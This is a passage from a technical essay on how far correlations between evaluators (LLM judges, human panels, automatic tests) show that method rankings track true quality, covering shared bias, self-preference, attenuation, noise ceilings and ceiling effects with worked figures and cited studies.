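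I find this reply convincing, provided that the difference in leniency is about the same for every method. The difference was similar across models in ReCITE, where the average scores from two judges, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, differed by 0.128 for outputs from DeepSeek R1, 0.122 for those from QwQ 32B and 0.114 for those from Llama 3.1 8B. Switching judges would therefore move all three models' averages by about 0.12 but change the differences between them by at most 0.014. Similarly, Thakur and colleagues' word-matching program was about equally strict with every model and still ranked them well.

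The same evaluator also has to score all the methods. If a leaderboard combines one evaluator's scores for older models with another's scores for newer models, even a constant difference in leniency can change the ranking.

A difference in spread also preserves the order, but it changes the size of the gaps. Suppose a company will replace method C with method D only if D scores at least 0.15 higher. Evaluator 2 puts D ahead by 0.2 and evaluator 3 by 0.1, so the company would switch only if it used evaluator 2. If it knows that evaluator 3's scores are half of evaluator 2's, it can double them. Finding such a conversion requires outputs that both evaluators have scored, and r measures how well a straight-line conversion can work. Even the best straight line from evaluator 3's scores to evaluator 1's leaves 1 − r², or 17%, of the variance in evaluator 1's scores unexplained.

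## Does a high correlation show that either evaluator is accurate?

Not without a further assumption. The argument from correlation to accuracy runs as follows:

1. The two evaluators' method means correlate highly.
2. The evaluators' errors are independent, so knowing how wrong one of them is about a method doesn't help to predict how wrong the other is.
3. Both evaluators must therefore be tracking quality, because nothing else would make their means rise and fall together.

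The conclusion does follow if the errors are independent. Let a be the first evaluator's correlation with true quality across the methods, and b the second's. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to quality, the correlation between the evaluators is

r = a × b

An r of 0.9 then requires both a and b to be at least 0.9, since neither can exceed 1. Both could also be −0.9 or lower, if the evaluators consistently preferred bad methods. Two equally accurate evaluators would each correlate with quality at √0.9, or about 0.95.

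Pearson's r can't show whether two evaluators' errors are independent, because a shared mistake raises it as much as a shared correct judgement. The five judges in *GIM* have an average correlation of 0.996, which would be nearly conclusive evidence of accuracy if they were independent, but they are all language models and may have the same weaknesses.

### Adding a shared bias

A simple model shows how much depends on independence. Write each evaluator's mean for a method as a sum of three unrelated parts:

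score = quality + shared bias + private noise

Shared bias is an error that both evaluators make in the same direction, such as favouring long answers. Private noise is everything peculiar to one evaluator, including any stable quirks. Call the variances of the three parts Q, S and N, and suppose they add up to 1. Only the private noise differs between the evaluators, so

correlation between the evaluators = Q + S

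The covariance between an evaluator's scores and quality is Q. Dividing it by the standard deviation of quality, √Q, gives

each evaluator's correlation with quality = √Q

Very different evaluators can therefore produce the same r:

| Quality (Q) | Shared bias (S) | Private noise (N) | Correlation between evaluators | Each one's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
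| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Scoring more outputs doesn't remove the evaluators' shared preference for long answers, because that preference affects every output of a long-winded method. Suppose the private noise in the third row comes entirely from random errors on single outputs, and the researchers score enough outputs to average it out. The correlation between the evaluators rises from 0.90 to 1, but each one's correlation with quality rises only from 0.45 to 0.47.

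Shared bias matters more when the methods are close in quality. If the variance in quality in the second row drops from 0.7 to 0.07 and the other two variances stay the same, the correlation between the evaluators falls from 0.90 to 0.73, which still looks reasonably high. But each evaluator's correlation with quality falls from 0.84 to 0.43.

The model's assumption that the shared bias is unrelated to quality may be too pessimistic for a given set of methods. If the methods that produce longer answers also produce better ones, a preference for length helps both evaluators rank them. The same preference would then lead both to overrate a new method whose answers are long but not good.

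### If we know how accurate one evaluator is

Researchers sometimes have independent reasons to trust one evaluator, for example when it is a panel of experts. A high correlation then limits the range in which the other evaluator's accuracy can lie, even if their errors are related.

Turn the means of evaluators A and B and the methods' true quality into z-scores. The best straight-line prediction of B from A is r(AB) times A's z-score, which leaves a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r(AB)²). The same goes for predicting quality from A. The correlation between B and quality is the product of the two correlations with A, plus the covariance of the two remainders. That covariance can't be larger than the product of their standard deviations, so r(BQ), B's correlation with quality, must lie within

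r(AB)·r(AQ) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(AQ)²)]

If evaluators A and B correlate at 0.9, and A correlates with quality at 0.5, then B's correlation with quality can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83 (0.45 ± 0.38).

| A's correlation with quality | Range for B if r(AB) = 0.90 | Range for B if r(AB) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.83 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 to 0.94 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
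| 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.95 |

We would expect the middle of each range if the part of B that A can't predict were pure noise. The bottom would require that part to be perfectly negatively correlated with the part of quality that A misses, which is unlikely in practice.

The *FindLink* judge correlated at 0.958 with human reviewers. If the reviewers' averages correlated with true quality at 0.9, the judge's scores would correlate with it at between 0.74 and 0.99. This range depends on the 0.9, which can't be derived from the correlation between the judge and the reviewers. A later section covers estimating it with a third evaluator. If nobody knows how accurate A is, we can't rule out the first row of the table, and both evaluators may be unrelated to quality.

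### Where shared bias comes from

Length and presentation are common sources of shared bias. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o reversed its choices in 39.4% of cases when they recast answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when they changed the length. If two judges share this weakness, a method that writes long lists gets higher averages from both.

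*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four LLM judges and found a length bias in all of them except Skywork. It also warns that a judge's correlation with human preferences can hide such peculiarities.

Judges can also share errors because of their training. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some use one model's outputs or ratings to train the next. Two judges from different companies may therefore apply the same standards for a good answer, including mistaken ones.

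Researchers can also introduce a shared bias by giving both judges the same prompt. If the prompt lists thoroughness as a criterion but not accuracy, every judge that follows it will overrate methods that are thorough but inaccurate.

### Evaluators that favour their own outputs

LLM judges often score outputs from their own *family*, meaning models from the same developer, and may prefer them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions without seeing which model had written them. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers when the prompt contained no scoring criteria, so the criteria alone don't explain the preference.

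A judge that gives its own family high scores may be right, if that family writes better answers. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) separated favouritism from deserved high scores by using human ratings as a measure of quality. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models scored all the answers. Their statistical model predicts each judge's score from the human rating and the judge's general leniency, then estimates how many extra points the judge gives its own answers and its family's. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra points to both. Two older Claude models gave almost none to their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

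*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) ran a similar test and found no clear preference for any of the three families whose answers it compared. The estimates ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Each comparison therefore needs its own test for self-preference, and ruling it out doesn't rule out other shared biases.

If an evaluator favours methods from its own family, the effect on r depends on which method benefits. Suppose that both evaluators' means for the five methods in the worked example are on a scale from 0 to 10, and that an evaluator adds two points to any method from its own family.

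| Who favours what | Evaluator 1's means (A to E) | Evaluator 2's means (A to E) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-preference | 2, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 2, 7, 6, 8, 7 | 0.91 |
| Both favour E, a strong method | 2, 6, 7, 7, 10 | 2, 7, 6, 8, 9 | 0.94 |
| Both favour A, the weakest method | 4, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 4, 7, 6, 8, 7 | 0.78 |
| Evaluator 1 favours E, evaluator 2 favours B | 2, 6, 7, 7, 10 | 2, 9, 6, 8, 7 | 0.68 |

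If both evaluators favour E, they widen an existing gap and r rises, but if both favour A, they narrow the gap that produced most of the correlation. Even a bias they share exactly can therefore lower r. Spiliopoulou and colleagues show the same contrast with simulated scores, where a fixed self-preference hides part of the gap if the judge's own answers are worse and exaggerates it if they are better. If the evaluators come from different families and favour different methods, r usually falls too.

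A judge may run on the same model as one of the methods it scores. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared systems that write research proposals, and used Qwen3.6-27B both to run their own system and to judge the main results. Their system scored 14.0% higher than the best open-source rival running on the same model. Self-preference probably doesn't explain that lead, because the same model wrote the rival's text. It more plausibly explains part of their system's 5.9% lead over one that runs on Claude. A second judge from the Qwen family might confirm both leads and correlate highly with the first, but that agreement wouldn't help to show how much of either lead came from quality and how much from self-preference.

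### Judges that agree more with each other than with people

If two judges' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is r = a × b, where a and b are the two judges' correlations with quality. The judges therefore can't correlate more strongly with each other than either does with quality. Researchers can test this wherever they have a trustworthy human reference.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from an even smaller model on a scale of 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA's scores correlated with the people's average scores at 0.275, and Qwen's at 0.340. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, but would have correlated at about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340) if the judges had nothing in common except what the people also valued.

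Noise in the human ratings can't explain the difference, since pairs of human raters correlated at 0.967 on average. Answer length can't explain it either. LLaMA scored longer answers slightly higher and Qwen scored them slightly lower, and adjusting for length barely changed either judge's correlation with people. Both judges followed the same detailed scoring guide, which may be part of the explanation.

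Tiwari also had each judge score every answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%, so very little of their disagreement with people was random. The study shows two evaluators agreeing about something that nine people did not reward. But the judges are small and dated, and the answers all came from one model, so the study can't show how well either judge would rank methods.

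Correlations between LLM judges' scores are easier to find than correlations between their errors. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared 13 openly available judges on three sets of answers. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on both HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's reference ratings, while humans produced those for the other two sets. Acharya and colleagues suggest that judges trained on similar ratings converge on similar scores.

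It is plausible that the reference ratings raised the correlation on UltraFeedback, but this is hard to confirm from these figures. The correlation between two judges is calculated without the reference ratings, so they could raise it only indirectly, through the judges' training. A wider range of quality among UltraFeedback's answers would also raise it. UltraFeedback's average correlation of 0.71 is the highest of the three, but that is no reason to think the judges were most accurate on it.

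### Swapping the judge in a comparison of nine systems

A more direct test is whether judges that reach the same conclusions as each other also reach the same conclusions as people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, in which a user asked a question, saw two anonymous answers and voted for one. Nine systems wrote the answers. Five judges from three companies read each battle twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the result counted as a tie unless the judge chose the same answer both times.

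Han and Kim ranked the nine systems by their wins and losses under each judge, then compared each ranking with the voters' ranking using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.89 each for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 each for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. At these three values, a judge orders 2, 6 and 15 of the 36 pairs differently from the voters, respectively. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

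The next question was whether a conclusion is more likely to be right when a second judge confirms it. The votes showed a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite both agreed with the voters on 22 of them and were wrong about the same one, so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the mistake. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right about 7. Haiku and Luna reached the same conclusion on only 8 pairs and were right about 7.

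Han and Kim write that, without human votes, a conclusion of Haiku's that Flash-Lite confirms and one that Luna confirms "look the same from the inside." This is true of any single comparison. Someone who compared many pairs would notice that Haiku and Luna seldom reach the same conclusion, but could not tell which of them was wrong. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may also have affected its result.

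The errors behind these rankings follow a pattern. This table shows how much higher each judge scored a company's systems than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5:

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.159 | −0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.154 | −0.169 |
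| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.125 | −0.145 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.066 | −0.032 |
| Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.105 | −0.062 |

The judges Opus and Sonnet differ from the voters in almost the same way. Both rank Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters put it seventh. A researcher who compared the two judges would find close agreement and might take Claude Opus 4's fourth place as confirmed. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't reliably fix this, because OpenAI's Luna favours Anthropic's systems even more.

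Haiku and Flash-Lite also differ from the voters in the same way, but probably because their choices are more consistent than the voters'. The voters ranked the Google and OpenAI systems highest, then Alibaba's, Mistral's and Anthropic's, and the two judges' differences from the voters follow that order. Individual votes are erratic, which pulls the voters' win rates towards 50%. A judge with the same tastes but more consistent choices would produce more extreme win rates, and so the same pattern. Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google's systems is also doubtful, since Anthropic's Haiku favours them nearly as much.

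### Is a disagreement with one voter an error?

Judges often disagree with the same vote, which looks like strong evidence of shared bias. Han and Kim found that Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the 2,351 battles in which all three chose a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 battles. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

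But each battle has only one vote, and the voter may be careless or have unusual tastes. If the voter chooses the answer that most people would consider worse, every good judge will disagree with the vote.

Suppose a quarter of votes go against the answer most people would prefer, and each of three judges independently makes the unpopular choice 16% of the time. Each judge then disagrees with the vote in 33% of battles. If those disagreements were independent, all three judges would disagree with the vote in 3.6% of battles. They actually do so in about 15%, almost entirely because of the votes that go against the preferred answer. This is very close to what Han and Kim found, although these hypothetical judges share no bias. Han and Kim likewise describe their result as shared disagreement with the vote rather than shared error.

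The Arena team's figure is harder to explain this way. If the twelve judges were always right when unanimous, voters would have chosen the worse answer in 39% of those battles, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Users know why they asked the question, so they may reasonably value things that judges overlook. Some of the twelve judges had also written one of the answers they were judging. The figure probably reflects both noisy votes and preferences that the judges share but users don't, in unknown proportions.

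### Judges compared with 100 people

More human judgements per item reduce the noise. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions with 100 human answers each and treated the majority answer as correct. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine language models from seven families answered 1,000 of these questions.

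Kohli recorded where each model was wrong and correlated these records for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

where k is the number of judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if they had been independent. Part of the overlap was a shared bias towards one answer. Where all nine were wrong, about half of their mistakes consisted of seeing a contradiction that the majority of people did not see.

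Difficult questions mislead everyone, which could make errors correlate without any shared bias. Kohli estimates that difficulty accounts for only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Using models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60.

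Rewording the prompt barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. All nine judges received the same new wording each time, so these results don't show that sharing a prompt is harmless. Testing that would require giving different judges different prompts.

Kohli's results are the clearest evidence here against assuming that LLM judges make independent errors. However, they concern single questions, and errors on single outputs don't distort a comparison of methods if they affect all the methods equally, as the errors of Thakur and colleagues' word-matching program roughly did. The Han and Kim table is more relevant to an across-method correlation, since it shows judges differing from voters in the same direction for whole groups of systems.

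### Evaluators built on different principles

Independence is more believable if the evaluators work in different ways. Suppose an LLM judge rates a set of programs, and an automatic test counts how many of them give the right output. If the two sets of method means correlate at 0.9, the judge's bias towards tidy formatting or long comments is an unlikely explanation, because neither affects the test. The same correlation between two LLM judges would be much weaker evidence that either is accurate.

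In the model with shared bias, if researchers can argue that this bias accounts for at most 0.1 of the variance in each evaluator's means, an r of 0.9 implies that quality accounts for at least 0.8. Each evaluator then correlates with quality at 0.89 or more. If shared bias could account for 0.7 of the variance, the lower bound on that correlation drops to 0.45.

Evaluators with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, and the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper lists several possible causes, including an overly literal reading of the scoring criteria, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks. Some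 of the disagreement with the human labels may also come from the human raters, who did not always agree with each other. The paper's data can't separate these explanations.

People and LLM judges differ far more than two LLM judges do, so a high correlation between a person's scores and an LLM judge's is better evidence of accuracy. But people and LLM judges can still share biases. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier research that found style and appeals to authority swayed both people and language models. Developers also train many language models on human preferences, which can pass people's biases on to the judges. If hurried raters reward confident, well-formatted answers and an LLM judge has learned to do the same, both will give high scores to a method that writes such answers, even when the answers are wrong. Raters who check the facts before scoring are less likely to make that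 mistake, so their agreement with the judge is better evidence that it can recognise a correct answer.

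## Does a low correlation show that an evaluator is inaccurate?

A low correlation between two evaluators shows that at least one evaluator's mean scores track quality poorly across the generation methods tested. It doesn't show which evaluator this is, or why. That evaluator may have poor judgement, but it may also have scored too few outputs or rated something other than the quality in question.

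### How far apart two accurate evaluators can be

Suppose both evaluators' means correlate with true quality at a or more, where a is positive. The bottom of the range given in the previous section then becomes

correlation between the evaluators ≥ 2a² − 1

*When is correlation transitive* proves this result. To picture it, we can treat each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so that a correlation of 1 is an angle of zero and a correlation of 0 is a right angle. If both evaluators' arrows are within 39° of the arrow for quality, each evaluator's correlation with quality is at least about 0.78. The two arrows can still be up to 78° apart, so the correlation between the evaluators could be as low as about 0.21.

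If two evaluators have a correlation of 0.2 over a given set of methods, they therefore cannot both correlate with quality above about 0.77 on that set. The table gives this limit for other values of r. The last column gives the accuracy a that two equally good evaluators would have if their errors were independent, in which case r = a².

| Correlation between the evaluators | Limit that both can't exceed | Each one's accuracy if errors are independent |
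|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The limit is loose, because two evaluators reach it only if their errors are exact opposites. It also doesn't show which evaluator is inaccurate. With an r of 0.2, either evaluator could be perfect while the other correlates with quality at 0.2, or both could be unrelated to quality.

All three correlations must be calculated on the same methods. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out when two correlations guarantee a third, in order to link variables from different studies. Linking evaluators across different sets of systems is risky. If two judges each correlated at 0.95 with experts on last year's systems, they must have correlated with each other at 0.80 or more on those systems. They could still correlate at 0.2 on this year's systems, especially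 if these are closer in quality.

The limit on how strongly both evaluators can correlate with quality depends on the true correlation between them, which researchers can only estimate. With ten methods, an observed r of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.74 by Fisher's formula. If the true value were 0.74, both evaluators could correlate with quality at 0.93. Random errors in the scores can also make r low even when both evaluators would rank the methods well given more outputs.

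### How random errors lower the correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904. It depends on each evaluator's *reliability*, the share of the variance in its scores that would recur if it scored again:

observed r ≈ true r × √(first evaluator's reliability × second evaluator's reliability)

Random errors in one evaluator's scores are unrelated to the other evaluator's scores, so on average they leave the numerator of r unchanged. But they also spread the scores out, which increases the denominator and pulls r towards zero, an effect called *attenuation*. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the evaluators' reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is about 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or 0.49.

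Averaging reduces the random errors. Let ρ be the reliability of a single output's score as a measure of its method, meaning the share of variance that lies between methods. The reliability of a mean over K outputs is then

Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. The table applies it to two evaluators who score separate samples of outputs, with a ρ of 0.1 and a true across-method correlation of 0.9.

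| Outputs per method | Reliability of each method mean | Expected r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

If both evaluators scored the same outputs, chance variation in those outputs would affect both sets of scores and keep r higher. If the methods were closer in quality, ρ would be smaller, and each mean would have to be taken over more outputs to compensate.

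Averages can still be very noisy. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared LLM judges with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. They averaged the ratings by occupation, often over only a few responses with one rating each. The reliability of these averages was about 0.09, so even a perfect judge's averages would correlate with the workers' at only about 0.30, the square root of 0.09.

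Random errors don't explain every disagreement in that study. They cancel out in the overall average, yet all 33 versions of the judges that Lyu and Thompson tested differed from the workers in average score, and 29 gave lower scores. The median gap was 1.18 points on a nine-point scale. This is evidence of a real difference in strictness, even where a low correlation between occupation averages would have meant little.

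### Comparing a correlation with its ceiling

The highest correlation that a perfect evaluator could reach with a noisy set of scores is the *noise ceiling*. It equals the square root of those scores' reliability. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) writes it as

ceiling = √[V / (V + v/n)]

where V is the variance in true quality, v is the average variance between ratings of the same item, and n is the number of ratings per item.

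*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from a single set of ratings, even if some items have more ratings than others. It first computes the variance of the items' average ratings. It then estimates how much of that variance is noise by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings and averaging over all items. Subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of V. To apply this to method means, researchers can treat each generation method as an item and the scores of its outputs as the ratings.

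Cumlin used the ceiling to examine DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people will rate the sound quality of speech. The test set had 2,500 clips with five human ratings each. The last column below shows the observed correlation divided by the ceiling, which corrects for noise in the human ratings.

| Clips | Observed r | Ceiling | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Band-pass filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
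| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

For clips with bursts of distortion, noisy ratings explain part of the low correlation, but DNSMOS Pro still does worse on them after the correction. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a similar case. Its predictions of how safe people would rate street images correlated with the ratings at 0.262. Noise in the ratings set a ceiling of 0.737, and dividing by it gives a corrected correlation of 0.355, so noise accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. The ceiling would have been 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.87 with 20.

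The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability, and it can produce a correlation above 1. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. A comparison of a dozen methods has far fewer items, so its estimate of the highest correlation that noisy scores allow is uncertain. The correction also doesn't make the scores less noisy. Someone who has to choose a method now must use the noisy averages, and the uncorrected r describes those.

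### One rater or the average of sixteen

The same evaluator can look poor or good depending on how many people it is compared with. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers rated ten AI-written business decisions on four criteria, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same decisions. The average rank correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158, but the judge's scores correlated with the managers' averages at 0.715.

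Both figures can hold because the average of 16 managers is much more reliable than one manager's rating. The Spearman–Brown formula works for raters as well as outputs, with ρ as the average correlation between two raters. For 16 managers it gives

(16 × 0.158) / (1 + 15 × 0.158) ≈ 0.75

and so a ceiling of √0.75, or 0.87. The judge's 0.715 fits comfortably below this. By the same reasoning, the judge would correlate with a single manager at only about 0.33. Researchers who had recruited just one manager might have rejected the judge.

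Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the group (0.715) more consistently than one manager follows another (0.158). This comparison favours the judge, because the judge is compared with an average and each manager with another individual. It would be fairer to compare one manager with the average of the other 15, for which the formula gives a correlation of about 0.34. The judge's correlation is still higher, but the gap is smaller. These figures are approximate, because the formula strictly applies to Pearson correlations (the judge's was 0.729) and the data cover only ten decisions, all from one model.

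A larger study supports this reasoning. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters judged how fluently people spoke a second language. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.39. The formulas predict a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average of all 80, and the measured value was 0.62. A perfect evaluator could have reached at most 0.99.

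*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) used the fairer benchmark, correlating each of 36 participants' ratings with the average of the others. A GPT-5 judge did better than 29 of them, and matched the group average about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants would. Averaging more participants raised the correlation substantially, but averaging several runs of the judge raised it only a little. Averaging runs can cancel random errors, but not the preferences that every run shares.

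### Judges that change their scores

LLM judges make random errors, since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. It measured each judge's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article, and the other was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie.

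| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of conversation pairs. All three judges are openly available models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be more consistent.

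Taking the majority verdict of three runs made every judge more accurate on the summaries. Qwen3's accuracy, for example, rose from an average of 79.4% for single runs to 80.6%. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off random sampling so that a judge would always give the same answer, but accuracy was then slightly lower than in an average single run. Such a judge has no visible random error, but it still repeats its mistakes. Tiwari's small LLaMA judge, for example, was highly consistent but correlated only weakly with people.

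An inconsistent judge can still produce a reliable mean score for each method if it scores enough outputs. A low alpha on individual outputs is therefore a good explanation for a low correlation across methods only when few outputs are scored per method or the methods' mean scores are close.

### Reliable raters who measure different things

Two evaluators can both be highly reliable and still have a correlation near zero. The clearest example comes from SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rate them too. These are the pooled correlations:

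| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. A researcher who had only the crowd's ratings would have concluded that the judge was useless. A better judge would not have changed that conclusion, because across six sizes of the same model, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

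Random errors don't explain the low correlation between the experts and the crowd. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so correcting the correlation for noise raises it only from 0.04 to 0.05. The correction assumes that reliable ratings measure the right thing, but reliability shows only that the members of a panel agree with each other. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, but their ratings reflected something different from what the experts saw.

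Narayanan calculated how much of the variance in each panel's ratings came from differences between systems. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance would produce. Differences between articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, about twice what chance would produce. The crowdworkers apparently responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

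This matters even more for an across-method correlation. A variance share of 1% over 16 systems with 100 summaries each implies that the crowd's method means have a reliability close to zero. The experts' method means have a reliability of about 0.97. The crowd's figure of 0.83 was correct for single summaries, but correcting an across-method correlation requires the reliability of the method means.

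A large share of variance between methods doesn't prove that an evaluator is accurate, either. In the same data, differences between systems account for 34% of the variance in the logarithm of summary length, so a program that only counted words would pass this check as easily as the experts.

Narayanan's results don't establish that the experts were right. In a second round of rating, the experts could see each other's earlier scores, which may have made them agree more. The crowdworkers had no such round. Because the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, the cause of the divergence is unclear from the data. Still, the results show that a low correlation with "human ratings" may depend on which humans the researchers asked.

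### Scores that bunch at the top, and curves

A *ceiling effect* occurs when an evaluator gives many methods the top score and so can't separate them. Suppose one evaluator's means for five methods are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a more lenient evaluator with a five-point scale gives them 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0.85. If researchers test only the best three methods, the second evaluator gives them all a 5 and r is undefined. With a little random error in the scores, r would be defined but determined by chance. Rescaling the scores can't recover the lost differences, but harder items or a scale with more room at the top can reveal them.

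Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute their weakest result to a ceiling effect. For how actionable the decisions were, the rank correlation between the judge and the managers was 0.53, which was not statistically significant, and both gave high scores, averaging 4.10 and 4.61 out of 5. High human scores alone can't explain the low correlation, because the managers' average was even higher (4.66) for whether a decision respected its constraints, and there the correlation was 0.90. The judge averaged only 3.20 on constraints, so its scores may have had more room to vary. The difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance, because each is based on only ten decisions. By Fisher's formula, their 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.15 to 0.87 and 0.62 to 0.98.

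A curved relation can also lower r, as it did for the lenient judge in an earlier section. If the curve turns back down, r can fall to zero. Suppose one evaluator rewards detail without limit and gives five methods mean scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A second evaluator prefers a moderate amount and gives them 1, 4, 5, 4 and 1. Both r and the rank correlation are 0, although the first evaluator's means completely determine the second's. A plot would reveal the pattern, but we would still need to know how much detail readers want to decide which evaluator is right.

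### Does averaging judges that disagree help?

Researchers sometimes treat low correlations between judges as a reason to combine them. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write "cards", standardised documents that describe an AI model or a dataset. Three LLM judges scored the cards. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 correlated at 0.54, but GPT-OSS correlated at only 0.10 with Llama and 0.23 with Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues argue that the judges have different perspectives, and that averaging their scores reduces the bias of any one judge.

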